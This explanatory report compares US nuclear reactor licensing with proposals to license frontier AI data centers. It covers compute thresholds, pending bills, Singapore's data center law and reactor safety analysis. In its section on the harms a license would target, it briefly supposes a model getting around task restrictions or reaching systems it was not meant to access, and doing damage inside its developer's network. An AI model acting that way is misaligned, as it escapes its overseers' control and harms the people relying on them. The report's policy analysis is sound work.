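# Nuclear Reactor Licensing as a Model for Licensing Frontier AI Data Centers

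## How a nuclear reactor is licensed, and why AI data centers are compared to one

In the United States, building or running a commercial nuclear reactor requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The license sets the plant's operating limits, determines which later changes need approval, and binds the owner until the reactor has closed and the site has been cleaned up.

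Since 2023, researchers, legislators and AI executives have compared powerful AI with nuclear technology, and some of them want AI to be licensed the way reactors are. One option is to require a government authorization, called a compute license, to operate a frontier compute facility. Such a facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. The US has licensed reactors for seventy years, but as of December 2026 the compute license is only a proposal and is not part of US law.

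### The regulator and its standard

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under federal license. It made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, which critics came to see as a conflict of interest. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Safety regulation went to the new NRC, while research and promotion went to a separate agency whose work the Department of Energy later took over. A compute license would again raise the question of whether to separate these roles, because a government eager to lead in AI might well assign licensing to the department in charge of promoting AI.

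Under the 1954 Act, the NRC may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. In practice the agency looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which requires neither certainty nor zero risk. Neither Congress nor the NRC has ever defined adequate protection by a single number. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may do so for safety measures beyond that level. The agency presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it meets the agency's detailed rules.

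The standard depends mostly on that presumption. It is usable because thousands of pages of rules and decades of operating records spell out what it requires. Someone drafting a compute license could easily copy the phrase but would still have to write the rules.

### A reactor license from permit to retirement

The traditional route has two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and shows how the plant would withstand specified accidents. NRC staff review the report, a standing committee of outside experts (the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards) advises the agency, and the NRC holds a public hearing. The design does not have to be complete yet. The NRC may grant the permit if it is reasonably sure that the applicant can settle the open safety questions before the plant is finished.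 NRC staff reviewed the reactor company TerraPower's permit application in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favors advanced reactors.

During construction, NRC inspectors check the work, and the company applies for an operating license with a final version of its safety analysis report. This second approval lets the company load fuel and run the reactor under stated conditions. The license includes technical specifications, which set binding operating limits such as permitted temperatures and the safety equipment that must be working. Reactor operators also need their own licenses.

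A nuclear plant changes over the decades it runs, and a good part of reactor regulation consists of controlling changes to its licensing basis, which is the set of rules, commitments and analyses it must keep to. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner may make many changes without the NRC's prior approval if they meet set criteria. For example, a change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. A change that fails any of these criteria, or that affects the technical specifications, needs a license amendment approved by the NRC. The NRC can also impose a new requirement on a plant it has already licensed, which is called a backfit, but it usually has to justify doing so.

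The first operating license lasts up to 40 years, and under current rules each renewal can extend it by up to 20 more. The NRC ends the license only after the owner has permanently shut down the plant, dismantled it and cleaned the site.

### Three rulebooks and two proposals to rewrite them

NRC rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), three parts of which offer different routes to a reactor license. Part 50 contains the two-step process just described. Part 52 allows a combined license, a single approval to build a reactor and then operate it once the plant has passed specified tests. It also lets the NRC approve a site or a standard design in advance, so that later applicants do not have to argue those points again. Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the newest large reactors in the country, were licensed under Part 52.

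Congress required Part 53 in a 2019 law, and the NRC published the final text on March 30, 2026. Its official title describes it as a "risk-informed, technology-inclusive" framework. The older rules were developed for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some of them specify which accidents an applicant must analyze for that design. Part 53 relies more on safety outcomes and on probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often accident sequences should occur and how bad they would be. This approach is appealing for AI because a rule written around this year's chips would become outdated far faster than one written around water-cooled reactors. But Part 53 has no track record yet, since the NRC had received no applications under it by mid-November 2026, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026), who cites the agency's rule notice in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review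 Board Down to Statutory Minimums*.

All three parts are now under revision. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Two of the resulting proposals would affect nearly every step of reactor licensing.

| | Proposal of July 1, 2026 | Proposal of September 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices | Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight |
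| Docket | NRC-2025-0975 | NRC-2025-1138 |
| Main subjects | What counts as construction; design changes; changes without prior approval; emergency planning; siting; quality assurance; renewal terms; new fuels | Earthquake design; control-room staffing; new requirements for existing plants; reporting of events and defects; financial qualifications; decommissioning |
| Comment period | 45 days, closed August 31 | 30 days from publication |
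| Planned final date | February 26, 2027 | March 31, 2027 |

The July document is 553 pages long, and Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 separate measures in it. Most of them loosen or replace fixed requirements, often by adding an optional alternative to the existing route. The draft analysis in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates net savings to the agency and the industry of $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the contents of the September package, which covers the operation of existing plants as well as new applications.

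Neither proposal is final as of December 5, 2026, so the existing text still applies. The executive order's 18-month deadline for the final rules passed on November 23. The planned dates in the table come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which collects the NRC's schedules as of September 1. Those schedules have been fairly accurate. A rule on contested hearings was planned for October 20, and the NRC announced the final version on October 30, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A rule that lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors came out slightly early. The rule narrowing the role of the outside expert committee was due on September 30 and appeared on November 17; it takes effect in February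 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections first. Based on that record, the two large packages could slip by weeks, perhaps a couple of months. Anyone who copies an NRC provision into a compute license before they are final should check whether it comes from the existing or the proposed text.

### What a frontier compute facility contains

From outside, a frontier compute facility looks like a very large warehouse with its own electrical substation. It contains racks of specialized AI chips, fast network links that let the chips work together on one problem, storage, and cooling equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any set of chips that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Linked buildings may therefore count as one facility.

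The facility trains AI models and runs them. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. During deployment, the chips run the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer requests or carry out tasks.

Engineers measure the work of a training run in floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a facility can perform them, much as a power plant's capacity is the rate at which it can deliver energy. Suppose a company plans a facility with 500,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The facility's peak rate is 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a training run keeps the chips at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it uses about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A regulator licensing the building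 would know its peak rate but not the FLOP each run will use, because the operator could use the same chips for one giant run or hundreds of small ones.

A compute license would be meant to prevent three kinds of harm. People may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Thieves may copy the model's weights and then run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The model itself may also act in ways its operators didn't intend, such as getting around restrictions on a task or gaining access to systems it wasn't meant to reach.

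Licensing the building would address some of these risks better than others. It fits theft best, because an inspector can check guards, locked racks and tight network controls on site. If a model gets around its restrictions, staff at the facility can cut the connection or the power, provided they notice in time. Misuse is the hardest to address, because harmful requests arrive over the same connection as millions of harmless ones, and whether they succeed depends mostly on the model and its safeguards.

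### How the comparison arose

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the most public push for AI licensing when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. That is close to an NRC for AI, though Senator Lindsey Graham, not Altman, brought up the NRC at the hearing. Altman agreed that tools like OpenAI's should need a license. Later that month, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues named a different nuclear model in writing, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs around the world.

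Sastry and colleagues supplied the argument for starting with hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find large clusters of them, count them, and deny them to particular buyers. Very few companies can make them. For these reasons, an appendix to the paper compares computing power to uranium, as an input that a government can control when it cannot control the knowledge. The paper acknowledges limits to the comparison, and Hatz (2025) picks out two in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Chips emit no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and trained weights, once released, spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

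Hatz's chapter reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group draws on agencies such as the NRC. It is also the newest, and Hatz calls it "quite optimistic". In this group, Wasil and colleagues propose that developers should have to show that their risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, much as a reactor applicant must show that its plant is safe. Others propose a single outside regulator with deep technical knowledge, or a liability scheme like the one for nuclear accidents.

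The optimism should be discounted somewhat because Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI, which leaves out anyone who looked at the nuclear record and recommended nothing. Several works in the domestic group also draw on aviation, medicines or finance, so the count overstates their support for reactor licensing in particular.

Much of the debate over "the nuclear analogy" is about nuclear weapons or the IAEA rather than reactor licensing. Comparisons with weapons concern whether deterrence or arms control between rival states could keep a race for AI from ending badly. Comparisons with the IAEA concern checking whether states keep their promises to each other; the agency does not license power plants and cannot order one to close. The NRC deals with companies under a single government, which can inspect them, fine them and shut them down. Critics may therefore be right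 that countries disagree about the dangers of AI, or that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, without weakening the case for a domestic compute license.

Other objections in Hatz's review do carry over. AI has uses across the whole economy, it changes faster than institutions do, and nobody can yet work out a model's behavior from its internals the way an engineer can with a cooling system. The point about weights may be the hardest for a license on a building to address, because a model trained in a licensed facility can leave it as a file and run on chips that no regulator has inspected, whereas a reactor's fuel stays on the site and under the license.

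## What the license should attach to: the building, the company, the training run or the model

A reactor license ties one company to one plant. The company cannot transfer the license without the NRC's written consent, and it needs a separate license for each reactor it runs. This works because the hazard stays in the plant, so whoever controls the plant controls the hazard, and inspectors know where to find it.

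One company may own an AI data center, another may rent it to train a model, and customers may then run the model on chips that neither company controls. Anyone drafting a compute license therefore has to decide early whether it authorizes operating a building, being an AI developer, carrying out a training run, or releasing a model. The choice determines who applies, when they apply, and what the regulator can stop. Existing proposals and bills cover all four options, and some combine them.

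### An example facility

A hypothetical frontier compute facility has 100,000 accelerators (specialized AI chips). Each performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, two and a half times the rate of Nvidia's older H100, which many proposals use as their unit. The site draws about 200 megawatts. Its four identical halls each have 25,000 accelerators and 50 megawatts of power. The owner starts up the first hall as soon as it is ready and adds another every three months, so the last one starts nine months after the first.

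The facility's peak rate is 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 90-day training run lasts 7.776 million seconds, and at 40 percent utilization it uses

2.5 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 8 × 10²⁶. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. The same chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a rule that mentions only "FLOP/s" leaves a factor of two for the lawyers to argue about.

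### The building

The main reason to start with the building is that a government can find and count chips, which is also the reason Sastry and colleagues gave for governing hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says chips also have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build security functions into them. He describes chips that confirm their own location, or that refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list. The second function would cap the size of a cluster without an inspector having to count racks.

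ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, proposes a license of this kind in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Cloud providers and data centers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment, so the threshold is equivalent to about 100 H100s drawing about 100 kilowatts.

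*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under international agreements. Four of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, give numerical thresholds. Some thresholds trigger licensing or monitoring, and others mark the point above which an activity would be illegal. The thresholds for computing rate convert as follows.

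| Rate | H100s | Chips in the example | Power, using H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | 6 | 16 kilowatts | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 40 | 100 kilowatts | License (ControlAI; Miotti and colleagues) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 400 | 1 megawatt | Reporting (Aguirre) |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10 megawatts | Ban (Miotti and colleagues) |
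| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 40,000 | 100 megawatts | Ban (Aguirre) |

Aguirre's lower number triggers a duty to report, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a licensing threshold. The higher number limits the computing rate behind an AI model's outputs rather than a building's capacity, so the example facility could stay open under Aguirre's plan if no single AI system used more than about 40,000 of its chips at full speed. Under the ban that Miotti and colleagues propose, the facility's first hall alone would be six times too large.

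ControlAI's threshold looks too low for a license on the reactor model. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container, and the container's cooling would not reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 100 kilowatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Those counts include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, but they show the scale of the job. The NRC has thousands of staff and oversees fewer than 100 operating power reactors.

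A data center starts to stand out at about 10 megawatts, because it needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a site of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. That was a single small test, but a domestic regulator could also use sales records and electricity bills. A threshold near 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would give the regulator a few hundred sites to license and a fair chance of noticing any that didn't apply.

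Any fixed limit on computing rate will become outdated as chips improve. The newer chips in the example reach 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with about 8 megawatts, and later ones will need less power. Aguirre acknowledges that faster hardware would make a fixed limit apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even to individual chips.

### Singapore's license for data center operators

The closest existing model for licensing the building is the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). The government introduced it on September 8, and parliament passed it on October 7 (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). It takes effect on a date the minister chooses.

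Part 4 requires a license to operate any data center in Singapore with a "critical IT load" of 3 megawatts or more, meaning the maximum power the site is designed to supply to its computing and network equipment. The operator is whoever controls the site's operating, maintenance or environmental policies, even if the site serves only the operator's own needs. If several parties share that control, the one with the greatest authority needs the license.

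Much of Singapore's data center licensing resembles reactor licensing. Each license specifies the load at which the center may run, and the regulator can lower that figure as a penalty. The regulator also sets how long the license lasts, and the operator can't transfer it without written approval. Operating without a license can bring a fine of up to S$100,000, plus S$10,000 a day if the offense continues after conviction. A licensee that breaks its conditions can face a penalty of S$1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

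Its purpose is quite different, however. The regulator must consider the operator's experience, the center's energy and water efficiency, and the public interest. It may also consider factors such as carbon emissions and the applicant's value to the economy, and it may refuse a license on national security grounds. None of the listed criteria concerns what the computers calculate, so an application for a center that trains the world's most capable model would be much the same as one for a center that stores bank records.

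The bill does have a separate license for security and resilience, which covers data centers of 10 megawatts or more and large cloud providers. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, explains that the concern is disruption. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data center interrupted banking services for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions to fail. Because the license aims to protect customers, it excludes data centers that operators use solely for internal purposes. A developer that trained models only for itself would therefore need the energy license but apparently not the security one. That exemption would be a mistake in a compute license, because a model under development is what a thief would want.

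Singapore's definitions and its choice of electrical power as a trigger would still be useful to a drafter in Washington, since an inspector can read a substation's rating more easily than a chip's performance. But power alone does not identify AI. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act has the same limitation, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. The bill would make every data center of 25 megawatts or more disclose its water use, electricity use and backup power, whether or not it does any AI work.

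The same bill does try to define an "AI data center" for its tax provisions. The site must have at least one graphics processor, and at least 20 percent of the site's use must be for developing or operating AI. The law firm notes that the bill doesn't specify how to calculate this share, which could be measured by floor space, electricity or computing time. The example facility could meet the definition one month and not the next if its owner switched a hall from AI to weather forecasting.

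### What a license on the building misses

An operator can avoid a size threshold by dividing its chips among several sites. Singapore counts a group of structures as one data center only if they are within the same facility. To stay under 3 megawatts per site, the owner of the example facility would have to spread its 200 megawatts over 67 sites. Changes in training methods make such a split more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten name training over slow connections as one of the trends that make compute limits harder to maintain. A drafter could respond by adding together all sites under common control, or all sites that work on the same run. Either rule would shift the license partly from the building to the company or the training run.

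Copied weights are a harder problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the model, and a few more provide the extra memory needed to run it. That is well below even ControlAI's threshold of 100. The example facility might train a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and a thief could then run a copy in a rented office.

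Someone who stole a fuel assembly, by contrast, would still need a reactor to run it, and would have to survive the journey.

### The company

A company license would apply to a developer at every site it uses, and the regulator would have little trouble finding the applicants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch has identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

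Recent policy has tended to regulate the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, after OpenAI's early push for licensing, a consensus emerged around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act would apply such a duty to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year, according to an ArcaMax news article. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, also varied its requirements with the size of the developer. Those requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike a license, none of these duties would require a developer to get permission before beginning.

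Revenue is a poor proxy for danger. The owner of the example facility could be a new, investor-backed company with no revenue in the previous year. It would fall below the $500 million line even if it completed an 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

If the owner leased two of its four halls to another developer, the owner would control the doors, the guards and the power, while the tenant would control the training. The owner, rather than the tenant, would probably meet Singapore's test of "greatest authority", but for a compute license the regulator needs to impose duties on both.

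Revoking a company license would also be extreme because it could shut down all of the company's facilities and products, including those with nothing wrong. A regulator would hesitate to do that to a firm that millions of people and businesses rely on. The NRC can order one reactor to shut down and leave the owner's others running. It examines the applicant's technical competence and finances as part of its review of a particular plant.

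### The training run

Training creates the capability that people worry about, so licensing the training run could stop a dangerous model before anyone has it. ControlAI's brief would require a license for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would have to present a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a fuller procedure, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model, the schedule, the expected growth in its capabilities, and the safety and security measures. During the monitored training run, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment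 for each to show that the model met it. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions for using it.

Licensing a model would resemble certifying an aircraft design, since a model can run in any data center much as a certified aircraft can fly from any airport. The comparison is weaker during training because a half-trained model, unlike the design of an aircraft nobody has built, is already a working system and may be worth stealing.

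Compute thresholds for training runs can be converted into the time a facility would need to reach them. At 40 percent utilization, the example facility performs 10²⁰ operations per second.

| Total compute | Time in the example facility | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 100 seconds | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours | Ban (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours | License (ControlAI; Miotti and colleagues), reporting (Aguirre) or ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
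| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |

Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP, which the facility would reach in 17 minutes.

A facility of this size could complete more than 300 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If each run needed its own safety case and decision, the regulator would be issuing almost one license a day to a single building. The first hall alone could complete such a run in under five days, months before the last hall opened. The 90-day run stays just under the 10²⁷ FLOP ban, but four more weeks of training would exceed the limit.

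Keeping the workload manageable means raising the threshold so that only a handful of runs qualify. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so the threshold has to fall to keep catching the same danger. *Certified Safe* itself lists the weakness of compute thresholds among its five main problems, and Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

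The boundary between one training run and the next is also unclear. A developer may stop and restart a run, or train an existing model further on a narrow set of skills. ControlAI covers this with its third license, the application license, for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the changes brought no significant gain in capability, but often nobody knows how large the gain is until the training is over.

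Whatever the license attaches to, enforcement would depend on the building. It is hard to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one from outside the data center, and the regulator would learn of most runs through the operator's declarations. ControlAI's brief says the purpose of its compute license is to keep large amounts of computing power from going into unregulated AI development.

### The model

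A license for the model would apply wherever the model ran, so it would suit misuse, which is the risk a building license handles worst. Aguirre proposes tiers of requirements that become stricter as capability rises. Developers of the weakest systems would only have to notify the regulator. For systems in between, licenses for development and deployment would be based on safety cases and audits. Developers planning the most powerful systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before development began.

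The US government has already controlled the release of particular models, though not under a licensing law. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 let companies voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

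The episode showed that the government can stop a model quickly. It is less useful as a template for a compute license, because export controls govern the transfer of sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals. Unlike the NRC's reactor rules, they don't include a safety standard that applicants can read in advance.

Most of the bills in Congress also focus on models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would apply government safety standards before both internal and external deployment and place evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER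 Act has no binding federal safety standards, but like the others it would let the government block dangerous models. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose work includes promoting American industry.

| Law or bill | What it applies to | Trigger | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Infrastructure Bill, Part 4 (Singapore, passed) | Building and its operator | 3 megawatts | License to operate |
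| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Building | 25 megawatts | Disclosure |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Company | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Company and model | Size of developer, in the July version | Transparency and outside evaluation |
| Secure AI Act | Model | Dangerous capability | Government access 21 days before release |
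| MONITOR Act | Model | Release | Approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Model and its development | Internal or external deployment | Government standards and testing |

The Secure AI Act, another of Warner's bills, shows how hard it is to define what is being regulated. It would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. Read literally, "could be modified to exhibit" could include many models whose weights are public, since anyone with enough money can train them further. The bill would give the National Security Agency access to covered models, but King & Spalding point out that developers could release them without the agency's approval, and even before it finished its tests.

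If a license is required only at release, a developer may use a new model internally for months without one. During that time a thief may copy the model, or it may do damage inside the company's own network. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized internal use first among the problems it identifies. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for independent examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI draft would require this. It would also let the regulator make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, presumably including computing power, which would bring the draft closer to licensing the training run.

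A model license also has little effect on thieves, who would use stolen weights without one, so the building license must still require the operator to protect the weights.

### Combining the four

A compute license should attach to the building, provided that it also names the company and sets conditions on the training runs inside. Models should have a separate approval. No bill in the table would divide licensing this way, and the argument for it rests on an analogy with nuclear law, which makes a similar division. A model approval could work like the NRC's advance approval of a standard reactor design. The regulator would examine the model once, and any licensed facility could then run it.

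The law on nuclear material is the better precedent for the weights, because the material, like weights, can be moved between sites. An NRC licensee may transfer it only to someone whose own license allows them to receive it, and must check this before sending it. A compute license could include the same rule, allowing the operator to send a covered model's weights only to another licensed facility until the model had its own approval for wider release. One difference is that weights, unlike fuel rods, can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. The operator therefore could not rely on an inventory to reveal a theft and would have to monitor what left the network.

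For the example facility, the license requirement could start at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or 10 megawatts of AI equipment, whichever came first, counting linked or commonly controlled sites together. The first hall would need a license from the start. Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could require notice to the regulator instead of separate licenses. A run of that size takes about 12 days, so the facility could produce at most 31 notices a year, and probably far fewer. If the owner rented out two halls, the license would also name the tenant, as a reactor license names co-owners. The tenant would be responsible for the training and the owner for the site.

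## The safety analysis a license rests on

Much of a reactor license depends on the accident calculations in the applicant's safety analysis report. These calculations determine the plant's operating limits and the list of equipment that has to work in an emergency. The rule that sets the report's contents, 10 CFR 50.34, has changed little since 1968, according to Power Magazine.

A compute license would need a document equivalent to a reactor's safety analysis. Without one, the regulator would have to guess at the limits for the example facility. Much of the reactor method applies to the building and its security, but it is harder to apply to the AI model.

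### Design-basis accidents

Part of the reactor analysis uses no probabilities. The applicant takes a fixed set of severe but credible accidents, called design-basis accidents, and calculates whether the plant would withstand each one. In one, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The emergency cooling system must then keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and meet other limits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the result is binary, because the design either meets the criteria or fails.

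The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Under the single-failure criterion, the applicant must also assume that the one safety component whose loss would do the most harm fails when it is needed. A plant that needs one emergency pump must therefore have at least two.

Reactors also have several layers of protection, a principle known as defense in depth. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its piping enclose the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them all. Emergency plans cover the area beyond the fence. The layers should be independent, so that whatever causes one to fail doesn't also disable the others.

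The accidents chosen for the safety analysis determine which equipment gets the strictest treatment. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would add a general definition of "design basis event" and focus the analysis on "credible, realistic risks". Experts disagree about which AI accidents are credible, so an AI regulator that borrowed that phrase would still have to decide which accidents it covers.

The method is weakest when several things go wrong together. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. That combination wasn't among the standard accidents.

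### Probabilistic risk assessment

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list every way they can think of that an accident could start, follow each one through the plant's safety systems, and estimate how often it would end badly. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, was the first to do this on a large scale.

The main tool is the event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. The simplified tree below uses invented but plausible numbers.

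A plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start 2 percent of the time. If the failures were unrelated, the probability of both generators failing would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But bad fuel or a maintenance mistake could disable both at once, so the analyst adds 0.001, for a total of 0.0014. With both generators out, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for eight hours, and it works 90 percent of the time. If the pump works, crews fail to restore power within the eight hours in 10 percent of cases. If it fails, they have one hour to restore power, and they fail half the time.

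| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | 0.03 × 0.9986 | 0.03 | Safe |
| No diesel, pump works, power back in 8 hours | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Safe |
| No diesel, pump works, power not back in 8 hours | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Damaged |
| No diesel, no pump, power back in 1 hour | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Safe |
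| No diesel, no pump, power not back in 1 hour | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Damaged |

The two damaging sequences have a combined frequency of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in 170,000 years. An analyst who left out shared causes of diesel failure would get 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of about 3.5.

Adding up the results for every starting event gives the plant's core damage frequency. A second measure, large early release frequency, covers only the accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. If containment failed early in a tenth of the core damage accidents in this tree, the tree would contribute about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year to that measure. NRC guidance uses benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release, though these aren't legal limits. If all of the roughly 95 US power reactors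 were exactly at the core damage benchmark, the country could expect about one core damage accident a century.

This plant would pass the single-failure test for a loss of grid power, because the test disables only one diesel generator and the other starts. Yet all the core damage in the tree comes from both generators failing. Risk studies pointed to the same weakness in real plants, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring reactors to cope with a complete loss of alternating-current power.

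Guerra and Khlaaf, in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, note that WASH-1400 relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and aging, and that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that same year brought its method back into favor, because an event tree can represent a mix of equipment failures and human errors.

The totals still deserve some suspicion. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, two and a half times the NRC's benchmark, though many of those reactor-years were in other countries with other designs. Analysts can estimate the probability of a rare accident because pumps, valves and diesel generators fail fairly often, which gives them many ordinary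 breakdowns to calculate from.

### What a compute applicant would submit

The closest equivalent for the example facility is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). British regulators set goals and leave the operator to argue that it has met them. Without detailed rules like the NRC's, a compute license would probably have to start with this approach.

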